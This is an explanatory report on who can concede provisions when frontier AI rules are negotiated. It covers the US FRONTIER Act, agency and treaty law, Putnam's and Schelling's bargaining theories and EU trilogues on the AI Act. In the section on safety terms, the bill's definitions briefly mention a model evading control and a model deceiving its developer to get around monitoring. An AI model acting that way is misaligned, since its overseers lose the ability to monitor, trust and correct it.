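# Negotiating frontier AI rules: who can concede a provision, and for whom

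## What is being negotiated, and who is at the table?

Frontier AI rules are the laws, codes and pledges aimed at developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Governments, legislators, companies and advocacy groups negotiate these rules. Most negotiators represent a party, a ministry, a board of directors or a membership, which may later reject the concessions they make.

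The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it can be to tell who can concede a provision. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the US Congress on July 23, 2026. It would place safety duties on developers of the largest models and bar states from adding their own duties in the same areas. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a rewrite that would let state laws survive if they were more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later she had not released the full text. Trahan made this concession on a bill she and Obernolte had introduced together, but he had not signed on to the changes and she might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame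 and colleagues, 2026).

The change does not legally require Obernolte's agreement. Any member of the House can file a bill alone, and Trahan will have to refile this one anyway because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress sits in January. The House, the Senate and the president must then approve it. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats cannot enact it by themselves. Obernolte matters because he might bring Republicans with him.

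### Which models count

"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Legislators need a threshold they can measure, and they have mostly based it on the amount of computation used in training. This is counted in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The count does not directly measure what a model can do.

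When training a general-purpose model has used more than 10^25 operations, the European Union's AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its maker. Several American texts set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. They include California's code, in the copy hosted by the legal site Counsel Stack, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another federal bill with the same threshold, for a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips would need a little under four months.

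A good deal of bargaining surrounds the computing-power threshold. California and the FRONTIER Act both count fine-tuning and other later training along with the original run, which brings in models that would otherwise fall below the threshold. The federal proposals also set financial thresholds. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, reserved its main duties for frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill has a "large" tier (revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, both over three years) and a "very large" one ($5 billion and $10 billion, respectively). A laboratory that spends billions and sells little would have escaped the June test but would probably meet the July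 one. The July bill also lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise these thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to act.

### Five safety terms

A safety term is a provision meant to reduce severe harm from frontier models. The July bill sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps someone build a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Five safety terms appear repeatedly in bills like this one.

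One is the published risk framework, a developer's written account of how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release or to use in-house. It names the capabilities that would count as a serious threat, the tests for them, and the company's response if a test comes back positive. Under the July bill, large developers would have to write, publish and comply with such a framework. A company that materially changed its framework would have 30 days to publish its reasons. Companies would still choose their own risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would write later.

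"Outside audit" can mean two different checks, and a negotiator can concede one of them while the word "audit" stays in the text. Under the July bill, a third party would check once a year whether a large developer had followed its own framework, so a developer that followed a weak framework would pass. Very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough and to report at least every six months. The standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the verifier a lot of discretion. In both cases the developer picks and pays the checker, although the bill forbids fees that depend on the result for the annual audit. The duty to hire a verifier would begin no sooner than a year after the department licenses the first one able to take clients.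 The advocacy group ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) complained that this market will take years to set up, while the bar on state rules would apply immediately.

Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. The July bill covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training and runs on), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The developer would have 72 hours to report from when it reasonably believes an incident has happened, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if lives are in imminent danger. A Utah bill that failed this year, HB 286, allowed 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

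Whistleblower protection stops a company from punishing staff who disclose a danger or a violation. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft covered employees and independent contractors who gave information about breaches of federal law in AI development or use. Utah's bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The July bill no longer seems to include the protection, since none of the nine sections listed in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) deals with whistleblowers. But it may have moved to another bill rather than been conceded, because Obernolte and Trahan split the June draft into 11 bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

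The most consequential of the five is the power to halt a model. The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. But the same section would also benefit developers, because federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way.

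Much of the industry hopes to get preemption, a federal law's displacement of state law, in return for provisions on this list, so preemption does not belong on the list itself. Before a December panel, Broadband Breakfast asked what companies would trade for it: audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protections.

### Bargaining for someone else

Suppose a union of 900 nurses is bargaining with a hospital. The nurses are the principal, the person or body that a negotiator acts for and whose consent a deal needs. They send a team of five negotiators. Before the talks, the nurses meet and agree that the team may accept only a deal that raises pay by at least 4 percent and adds no night shifts. Those instructions are the mandate.

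Three weeks later the team informally agrees with management on a 6 percent raise and one extra night shift a month. They don't have a contract yet, because the extra night shift is outside the team's mandate and the members have to vote on any deal. That vote is ratification, the principal's later approval, without which a negotiated text does not bind. (The word is most familiar from treaties, but a vote in Congress or a president's signature serves the same purpose.) The members vote on the whole contract at once. Provisions that people must accept or reject together make up a package, so a nurse who wants the raise but hates the extra nights has to accept both or reject both.

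The hospital might also invite a patients' group to a session. The group would be a proxy, meaning a body or person that speaks for others in a negotiation, with or without the power to commit them. It could not commit the patients, who never elected it and would not vote on the contract. A union can be a proxy that does have this power, since in the United States its contract generally covers nurses in the same bargaining unit who never joined.

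Members of Congress fit the example loosely. Trahan files what she likes and finds out afterwards who will vote for it; House Democrats did not meet to give her a figure and a red line. Company lobbyists fit better, but they are often proxies rather than negotiators. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, and speaks for its member companies in Washington. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he told a panel on December 1 that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," and that he called for a consistent national standard. The remark about preemption commits none of the member companies to accepting a federal floor, even if it could be heard as an opening, and any of them could lobby against one the next day.

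A proxy with no vote can still change a text. The consumer group Public Knowledge objected to the preemption clause in the June draft. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, she and Obernolte then narrowed the clause to the catastrophic-risk issues that the bill addresses, and the group now backs the bill. This account comes from a sponsor and is flattering to her. Such a deal is also limited, because Public Knowledge could settle only its own objection. ARI welcomed some of the changes but continued to oppose the preemption clause.

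Many groups in the Washington debate have taken positions on the June draft, but only members of Congress will have a vote. Hendrix lists two industry associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, as supporters of the draft, and the union federation AFL-CIO among the critics of its preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states opposed the draft's three-year freeze on state laws.

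Someone without a vote may even stop a bill, or help to. The White House has no formal role in Utah's legislative process, but in February it wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill had a Republican author, cleared a House committee without dissent, and died in the Senate after the letter. The White House's objection weighed heavily, though the sequence alone doesn't prove that the bill died because of the letter.

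### Four settings

People also bargain over safety terms outside Congress, through codes drafted under a law, voluntary company pledges, and agreements between states. The main example of a code is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which spells out how a developer can meet duties that the AI Act states in general language. The best-known pledge is probably the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made around the Seoul summit of May 2024. Agreements between states range from treaties, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, to declarations that create no legal duties, such as the one governments issued at Bletchley Park in 2023.

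| Setting | Who drafts | Who bargains | Who must approve | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | US: members of Congress and their staff. EU: the European Commission | US: sponsors, committee and party leaders, the White House. EU: Parliament and Council, with the Commission present | US: both chambers and the president, or two thirds of each chamber over a veto. EU: Parliament and Council | Fines, court orders, sometimes an order to stop. The July FRONTIER bill: up to $1 million per violation per day for most duties |
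| Code drafted under a law (the EU code) | Independent experts whom the EU's AI Office appoints | The experts and the AI Office, with companies, advocacy groups and academics commenting | The Commission and member states assess the text; each company decides whether to sign | No fine for breaking the code as such. The company loses a ready way to show compliance, and the Commission can fine it for breaking the Act |
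| Voluntary company pledges | Companies, often with a host government | Executives and officials | Whoever can sign for each company | Mostly bad publicity. A regulator may act if the pledge misled customers or investors |
| Agreements between states | Diplomats and other officials | Government delegations | Treaty: each state, by its own constitutional procedure. Declaration: the governments alone | Protest, retaliation or withdrawal. A court has a role only if the states gave it one |

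The penalties get weaker from the first row to the third, while approval gets easier. A company can sign a pledge in an afternoon. A bill needs hundreds of people to agree, most of whom did not help write it. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees before any of them could vote, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records.

The rows also influence one another. According to DLA Piper, the June draft's frontier provisions borrowed heavily from laws in California and New York and from a similar Illinois bill, so state legislators had already written part of a federal bill they will never vote on. The July bill would require a developer's framework to cover how the company incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches" to reducing risk. If it passed in that form, American auditors could end up checking for practices that companies had adopted in a voluntary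 pledge or that governments had endorsed at a summit.

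## What gives a negotiator the authority to concede?

A negotiator can have four kinds of authority. Authority to talk lets her meet the other side, explain a position and listen. Authority to propose also lets her offer a text or a trade. Authority to concede provisionally lets her agree to a provision on condition that her principal approves it later. Authority to bind, which is rarer, lets her complete the deal with her word or signature.

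The nurses' team in the hospital example could talk, propose, and provisionally accept any contract within the members' mandate, but it could not bind anyone. Trahan had authority to propose her rewrite without Obernolte, and Schruers needed only the authority to talk when he made his remarks on preemption.

People often overestimate the authority of the negotiator across the table. The Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Authority Do They Have?* describes a mid-level manager who offered a customer a large discount. When the discount never came, the customer sued, and the company replied that the manager had lacked the authority to offer it. Whether the offer bound the company depends on agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. In a textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) holds that a computer program cannot be an "agent" in this legal sense, meaning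 a person who acts for a principal.

### Private contracts

The usual American reference on agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law. Courts often follow it, although no legislature enacted it. Under it, a contract made by an agent can bind the principal through actual authority, apparent authority or later ratification.

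A negotiator has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes her principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated to her. If an AI developer tells Ana, its head of procurement, to hire an outside auditor for up to $2 million, and she signs a contract for $1.8 million, the contract binds the developer. Vague instructions would give her more discretion, because her authority depends on how she reasonably interprets them. Her authority can also lapse without anyone withdrawing it. If she learns that the developer is about to buy the audit firm, she should probably realise that it no longer wants the contract.

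Apparent authority depends on what the other party reasonably believes, and that belief must come from something the principal did. Suppose the developer has honoured several of Ana's contracts with the same auditor. It then cuts her limit to $1 million without telling anyone outside the company, and she signs for $1.8 million again. The new contract probably binds the developer, because the developer put her in the job and paid on the earlier contracts. She has broken her duty to stay within her actual authority, so the developer may have a claim against her, but it can't use the undisclosed limit against the auditor.

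Rasmusen (2004) explains such rules by the "least-cost avoider" principle, which puts a loss on whoever could have prevented it with the least effort or expense. The rule may seem hard on the developer, but the developer could have prevented the loss with one email to the auditor. Without the rule, auditors would have to investigate each client's internal spending limits before signing anything.

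Apparent authority has to come from the principal's conduct, so a lobbyist can't acquire it by announcing that he speaks for a company. The doctrine is also a poor guide to dealing with the US government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a government insurer's local representatives had assured farmers that the insurance covered their reseeded wheat, which the regulations excluded. The Supreme Court held that the farmers could not rely on the assurance. A company that reaches an understanding with a Commerce Department official therefore has reason to check what the official can legally promise.

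Ratification can make a contract binding even if the person who signed it had no authority to do so. Suppose a safety engineer signs the $1.8 million contract in the developer's name, and the auditor knows that engineers there cannot buy anything. The contract does not bind the developer. A week later the chief financial officer, who does have the power, reads it and tells the auditor to start work. DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes this as a one-sided expression of assent by the principal, after which the contract binds as if the engineer had signed with actual authority. The nurses' vote differs because both sides expected it from the start.

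A principal can ratify an act only if the person who acted was its agent or claimed to be. According to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, a federal appeals court applied this rule in a case where the plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified a marketing firm's unauthorised text-message advertisement. So if an advocacy group negotiates in its own name and a company later likes the result, the company has to make its own agreement.

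### Treaties

Governments have similar rules for one another. The main ones are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, although American officials accept much of it as customary law.

Under Article 7, most people representing a state need "full powers", a document in which the competent authority names them and says what they may do, such as negotiate, adopt a text or express consent to be bound. The document is unnecessary if practice or circumstances show that the state meant the person to represent it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need it. Ambassadors don't need it to adopt the text of a treaty with their host country, nor do delegates accredited to a conference to adopt a text there. Adopting a text settles its wording but does not bind any state,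 so an ambassador may be able to close a negotiation without being able to bind his country to the result. A digital minister at an AI summit is not among the officials listed as exempt from full powers.

Under Article 8, an act by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The International Law Commission, which drafted the articles, cited a 1951 convention on the naming of cheeses. One delegate signed it for both Norway and Sweden, although he apparently had authority only from Norway. Sweden later confirmed his signature by ratifying the convention.

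Article 12 deals with treaties that bind on signature, with no separate ratification. A delegate who is unsure of his government's approval can sign such a treaty "ad referendum", meaning subject to confirmation. If his government confirms the signature, it becomes a full one. A negotiator can therefore concede while making clear to everyone that the concession is provisional.

Articles 46 and 47 protect the other states. Under Article 46, a state cannot escape a treaty by arguing that its consent broke its own law on who may conclude treaties, unless the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest if it would be obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith. Nigeria argued at the International Court of Justice that a maritime boundary its head of state had agreed with Cameroon in 1975 was invalid because its constitution had required the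 approval of the Supreme Military Council. The court rejected the argument in 2002, partly because states have no general duty to keep track of their neighbours' constitutional rules.

Article 47 concerns private instructions, and works much as apparent authority did for Ana's auditor. Suppose a government tells its delegate to accept no foreign inspection of its data centres, and he signs a treaty that allows inspections. The government cannot use its instruction to undo his consent unless it told the other negotiating states about the limit before he signed. This matters only where his signature binds the state. If the treaty still needs ratification, the government can refuse to ratify it.

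### The acceptable range

None of these rules would make a legislator keep a promise to vote for audits, and no court would enforce such a promise. In politics, it mostly matters whether the negotiator has correctly judged what her principals will approve.

The standard account is by the political scientist Robert Putnam, who described many negotiations as a "two-level game" in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). At Level I, negotiators for the two sides reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents separately decide whether to ratify it. Putnam was thinking mostly of international talks, but he meant the model to also cover unions, coalition parties and committees of Congress.

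Putnam counts any decision a deal needs to take effect as ratification, including informal ones. If a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and its unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed even though nobody voted. Both sides must approve the same text, so each side's constituents can only accept or reject it, and an amendment amounts to a rejection unless the other side accepts it too.

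The acceptable range, which Putnam calls the "win-set", is the set of all deals a principal would ratify. Suppose X and Y are negotiating over outside audits of frontier models, on a scale from 0 (no audit) to 10 (a licensed verifier must approve every release). X's principals want strong audits but will accept 3 or more. Y's principals want weak ones but will accept 7 or less. Both sides would ratify any deal from 3 to 7.

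| Situation | X can accept | Y can accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 or more | 7 or less | 3 to 7 |
| X's mandate rises to 5 | 5 or more | 7 or less | 5 to 7 |
| X's mandate rises to 8 | 8 or more | 7 or less | None |
| X's mandate rises to 6 and Y's falls to 4 | 6 or more | 4 or less | None |

If the two negotiators split the difference, the stricter mandate of 5 moves the outcome from 5 to 6. X's side gets a stronger audit because its negotiator has less room to concede. With a mandate of 8, it gets no audit, even though Y would have gone as high as 7. Putnam reasoned that a wide range makes agreement more likely but also makes the negotiator easier to push around.

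A negotiator's mandate can differ from the range of deals her principals would accept. X's principals might instruct their negotiator to hold out for 8 but still vote for a 6 if she agreed to one. By following the mandate, she could lose a deal they would have approved. Putnam gives the example of a group choosing among deal A, deal B and no deal. Forty-five percent of the members rank A first, no deal second and B last. Another 45 percent rank B first, no deal second and A last. The other 10 percent rank B first, A second and no deal last.

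In a choice between the two deals, B wins by 55 to 45. But the ratification vote is between one deal and no deal, and A would also win that vote by 55 to 45, because 10 percent of the members prefer B to A but prefer A to no deal. If the group orders its negotiator beforehand to accept only B, it rules out a deal that most of its members would have approved. When the other side can accept only A, that order leaves the group with no deal.

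According to Putnam, people who would lose little without a deal will ratify fewer possible agreements, which narrows the range. On this logic, a developer that expects dozens of conflicting state laws should be willing to accept more in a federal bill than a state legislator who is happy with her state's law. A two-thirds voting requirement almost always leaves a smaller range than a simple majority. Public attention can narrow the range too, by bringing in people who care less about losing the deal. Trading across several issues can allow deals that are impossible on one issue alone, and negotiators may then trade safety terms for concessions on other issues.

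A party can break a deal in two ways. In voluntary defection, it can keep its promise but chooses not to. In involuntary defection, the negotiator means to keep the promise, but her principals refuse to ratify it. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing imports that raised the duty on some of them. Congress did not ratify the change, so the other governments lost the concession even though the American negotiators may have promised it honestly.

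Outsiders find it hard to tell voluntary from involuntary defection, and Putnam notes that a negotiator may pass off the first as the second. He adds that if negotiators knew exactly what range of deals each side would accept, they would never bring home one that was bound to fail. Involuntary defection therefore results mostly from misjudgment, and a record of accurate predictions about one's own side is useful in negotiations. Putnam credits the American trade negotiator Robert Strauss with such a record.

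His main case suggests that governments may worry about this kind of failure more than about cheating. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices. The agreement set no sequence or conditions to protect one government if another reneged. Germany and Japan irrevocably enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. He could have accepted their concessions and done nothing, but he went ahead. During the talks, the other governments had mainly worried about whether he could keep his promise.

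### When tied hands help

The idea that a negotiator can gain from having little room to concede goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, or forfeit $5,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, leaving him $2,000 worse off, so he is being honest when he refuses to go higher. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than keep the house then has to accept that price.

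A limited mandate can also make a negotiator's refusal to concede credible. In one of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises its representative to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for several months. In another, union officers stir up the membership before wage talks. If management might settle at $1.60 an hour and the members now expect $2, the officers can truthfully say that they would lose their jobs, or control of the members, by accepting less.

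A limit on a negotiator's authority strengthens their position only if the other side believes in it. Negotiators complain about their principals so often that the complaint is weak evidence of a real limit. A British diplomat whom Putnam quotes called it "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation." A limit written into law is easier to believe in. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators, a requirement anyone could check. Even a real limit may not hold, because the other side can bypass the negotiator. In Schelling's example, the seller could pay the third person to cancel the bet. In politics, the other side can lobby the negotiator's principal.

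The two sides' acceptable ranges must also still overlap after the negotiator has limited what she can concede, and she rarely knows where the other side's range ends. Suppose X's negotiator thinks Y's upper limit is equally likely to be 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. She must commit in advance to a single figure, which Y will accept or reject. Her principals consider a deal at 3 no better than no deal, so a deal at 6 is worth 3 points to them.

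A demand of 4 always succeeds and gains 1 point. A demand of 5 succeeds four times in five and gains 2 points when it does, for an average of 1.6. A demand of 6 succeeds three times in five, for an average of 1.8, and higher demands do worse. Committing to 6 is therefore her best choice, but it leaves her with no deal two times in five, even though a deal that both sides would ratify exists in every case. If Y's principals would also have preferred a deal, the tactic leaves both sides worse off. The best bargaining position for supporters of a safety term can therefore carry a large risk of getting no term at all.

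The tactic also fails if the other side has already committed itself, as in the last row of the table. Schelling imagines a seller who makes a binding commitment to $19,000 first. He also considers bargaining by letter, where each party can sign a final commitment before the other's arrives. Neither can then change position, and the sale falls through. Two legislatures could create the same deadlock for their negotiators by passing firm resolutions in the same week.

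### What studies of actual negotiations found

The evidence on tied hands is less developed than the theory. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing the idea in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations for the US government. This is a participant's impression, and he had the idea before he took the job.

The best-known test of Putnam's model is *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a book of eleven case studies that Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson. The cases cover negotiations on subjects such as trade, security and human rights, including American disputes with Japan over construction and semiconductors. In the concluding chapter, Evans found that leaders seldom tried to limit their own freedom to concede and seldom gained much when they did.

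Simon Hug and Thomas König found more support for the idea in *In View of Ratification* (2002), a statistical study of the negotiations on the EU's 1997 Amsterdam Treaty. They compared what the fifteen governments wanted on the issues in the draft treaty with the hurdles each would face in ratifying it at home. The governments dropped provisions that might have blocked ratification, and those with higher hurdles did better at removing provisions they disliked.

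The two results may be compatible. Evans was writing about leaders who deliberately limited their own room to negotiate, while Hug and König measured hurdles that already existed in national constitutions and parliaments. A constitutional hurdle is more credible than a show of anger that a leader has arranged. If this is right, negotiators over AI rules will gain more from a publicly known supermajority requirement than from a speech about red lines. The party facing the hardest vote at home may also often be the one that can get a provision deleted.

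Other studies found that concessions depend heavily on divisions within the side that makes them. Putnam's research on the Bonn summit concluded that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and that international pressure helped that minority win an argument it had been losing at home. Leonard Schoppa reached a similar result in a 1993 article comparing several issues in the US–Japan Structural Impediments Initiative talks of 1989–90. American negotiators got more on public works spending and the law restricting large shops, where many Japanese also wanted change, than on Japan's tightly linked corporate groups. This comparison is stronger than one between unrelated talks because the countries and negotiators were the same.

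Putnam reports that in half of the international crises Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied, the top decision-makers were not unified, and that knowing about the bargaining within governments significantly improved predictions of the outcome.

Researchers chose most of the cases in these studies because they were important or because domestic politics visibly mattered, so the cases can't show how often a negotiator's room to concede decides the result. Talks that never began because nobody expected ratification are mostly missing. The claim about Bonn also rests on a judgment about what three governments would have done without a summit, which Putnam admits is hard to establish.

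Richard Ned Lebow makes the more basic objection, in *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), that Schelling misrepresented how bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam actually went because he saw it through microeconomics and an American Cold War outlook. The 1956 essay predates the Cuban missile crisis, so the criticism does not undermine the arithmetic of the house sale, but it is a good reason to be careful about applying that arithmetic to governments, whose members may disagree about what they want and misread each other's signals.

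### How much authority to give, and how to check its use

A principal who has read Schelling might conclude that the negotiator should have as little authority as possible. Roger Fisher and Wayne Davis took up the question of how much authority an agent should have in "Authority of an Agent: When Is Less Better?", a chapter in *Negotiating on Behalf of Others*, edited by Mnookin and Susskind (1999). The book starts from the observation that most negotiation theory wrongly assumes people bargain for themselves.

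According to *Fisher and Davis have identified all but one of the following statements* (2016), a student quiz on Fisher and Davis's advice, a negotiator's authority should expand as she and her principals learn more about the other side. By the third meeting, for example, the principals may have learned that the other side cares a great deal about who picks the auditor and hardly at all about how often the audit happens. They can then authorise a trade that they could not have thought of earlier.

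According to the same quiz, principals should tell the negotiator mostly about their interests, priorities and alternatives, and less about specific settlement points. They should put specific instructions in writing. The quiz treats denying the negotiator any discretion over the process as contrary to this advice, which implies that principals should let her decide how to run the talks.

This advice is in tension with the tied-hands argument. A negotiator who knows only her principals' interests can explore options, but she has no fixed figure to cite when the other side presses her. Her principals can partly solve this by withholding the authority to bind them, because she can then truthfully say that the decision belongs to someone else. But the other side may hold back its best offer if it expects the principals to come back and ask for more, or it may refuse to deal with her and demand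 to see whoever can decide.

Keeping the final vote does not show the principal whether a particular concession was necessary. Suppose X's negotiator agrees to a 4 on the audit scale. Her principals will accept anything from 3 up, so they ratify it and never learn that Y would have agreed to 7. A ratification vote lets principals reject deals that are worse than no deal, but it doesn't prevent needless concessions within the range they will accept.

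Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The agent, here the negotiator, knows things that the principal doesn't and may also want different things. A negotiator might concede early because she is tired, wants credit for a deal, or needs the other side's goodwill on her next bill. Putnam found that in the Bonn summit negotiations, American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to put more pressure on the United States to cut its oil imports. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt of West Germany appeared reluctant to the end about a stimulus that he privately favoured. A German voter who heard that foreigners had forced the stimulus on the country would have had no easy way to find out that this was wrong.

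Legal duties help only with the worst cases, such as bribery. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a representative must act loyally and may not take a material benefit from a third party through her position unless the principal consents. But an honest negotiator who concedes too early has probably broken no rule, as long as she stayed within her instructions.

Principals could instead reward results. X might pay its negotiator only for a deal at 6 or above. That would stop her from settling for 4, but if Y's limit turned out to be 5, she would have no reason to accept 5, even though her principals would have welcomed it. The scheme has the same weakness as an inflexible mandate, because whoever sets the target has to guess the other side's limit.

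A principal can also watch the talks, but this changes what happens in them. According to McGraw Hill's summary of a textbook chapter on negotiation, a negotiator who wants to avoid concessions can make her actions visible to her constituents, while one who wants both sides to concede can shut the audience out. Closed talks therefore make it easier to reach a deal and harder for a principal to judge it. Schelling adds that a side with no public of its own has a particular reason to want closed talks, because secrecy prevents the other side from staking its reputation on standing firm.

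A principal who was not in the room can at least ask which offers the other side refused. If the drafts on file show that Y turned down a 6 and then a 5 before accepting a 4, X's principals have some evidence that the concession was necessary, though Y's negotiator may have been bluffing. If the file contains no offer above 4, the principals know their negotiator never made one in writing.

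## How do EU institutions authorise concessions?

The European Union makes most of its laws, including the AI Act, by having the European Parliament and the Council of the EU approve the same text. Voters elect Parliament's members directly, and each of the 27 national governments has a seat in the Council. More than 700 members and 27 governments can't bargain over wording together, so each institution sends a small team to closed meetings called trilogues. The European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposed the law, also takes part. Parliament's team and the Council's team both negotiate under written mandates, and both must then win a vote in their own institution.

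### From mandate to law

In Parliament, a committee puts one of its members, the rapporteur, in charge of a bill. The other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs, who follow the talks and can report back if the rapporteur concedes too much. The committee votes on amendments to the Commission's proposal, and the full Parliament can then vote on them too. The amended text is Parliament's negotiating mandate. In March 2026 Parliament adopted its mandate for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, by 569 votes to 45, according to Conventus Law. Two committees shared the bill, so Parliament had two lead negotiators, Arba Kokalari of Sweden and Michael McNamara of Ireland.

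The Presidency negotiates for the Council and passes from one government to the next every six months. Spain held it in late 2023 and Cyprus in the first half of 2026. The Presidency takes its mandate from Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, and has to speak for all 27 governments whatever its own government thinks. Those governments bargain over the mandate's contents. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* reports that in 2026 France and Spain, with German and Slovak support, got a ban on AI that produces sexual deepfakes into the Council's text.

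If a deal would require a concession that the mandate does not allow, the Presidency can ask Coreper for a "flexibility", which is permission to depart from the mandate on a named point. Coreper can also set a red line, a point the Presidency must not concede. The Presidency's authority to concede can therefore change from week to week.

The Commission has no vote on the final text, but it has some power over what Parliament and the Council can concede. Under the EU treaties, the Council needs unanimity to adopt an amendment that the Commission opposes. A single government can therefore block such a concession, even if it would have passed easily with the Commission's support.

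The teams work from a "four-column document". The first three columns hold the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate and the Council's mandate, and the fourth holds the draft agreement. Officials fill in as much of the fourth column as they can at technical meetings, and the politicians negotiate the rest. The Cypriot Presidency sent Coreper one of these documents with an April 17 note, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Council of the EU, 2026). Green rows marked provisional agreement, and the wording in yellow rows depended on unresolved political questions. The Presidency believed that all the green rows fell within its mandate, but it asked the ambassadors to confirm them anyway.

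A successful trilogue ends in a provisional agreement. Negotiators reached one on the Omnibus early on May 7. Coreper approved it on May 13 and authorised the Presidency to write to Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. In such a letter, the Presidency tells Parliament that the Council will adopt the agreed text if Parliament adopts it unchanged. Parliament approved the law on June 16 and the Council on June 29.

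Until those two votes, either institution can still reject the text or amend it, though an amendment would reopen the talks. Governments sometimes back out. In March 2023 Germany held up a law ending sales of new combustion-engine cars from 2035, although negotiators had agreed on it the previous October and Parliament had since approved it. The Council adopted the text unchanged later that month, after the Commission, the only institution at the trilogue without a vote, promised Germany a separate route for cars that run only on synthetic fuels.

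Lawyers and translators also revise the text between the deal and the votes. For the Omnibus, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the changes from trilogue to final text as "mainly technical".

### What outsiders can see

The institutions do not normally publish trilogue drafts during talks. Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, asked Parliament for the four-column documents from some ongoing negotiations, and it withheld the fourth column of two documents. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the EU's General Court annulled the refusal. The court held that Parliament could not treat every fourth column as confidential. Parliament had to show that releasing a particular text would seriously undermine its decision-making, and that this risk was foreseeable and not just hypothetical.

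That gives outsiders a right to request documents, which is less useful in a fast negotiation. De Capitani won his case two and a half years after he sued, while the Omnibus went from its first trilogue to a deal in six weeks.

Leaks can make documents available before they are officially published. The Council marked the April 17 note "LIMITE", meaning restricted circulation, but the news service Table.Media hosts a copy. The Council's document server now has a later note from April 30 and 21 governments' comments on a draft of the mandate (Council of the EU, 2026). A well-connected trade association can probably follow a trilogue as it happens, while most citizens can only piece it together afterwards.

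Openness can also weaken the Council's bargaining position. The April notes list, in order, the further steps the Presidency was considering. A Parliament negotiator who read one of them before a trilogue would have had good reason to refuse the first offer.

### Foundation models in 2023

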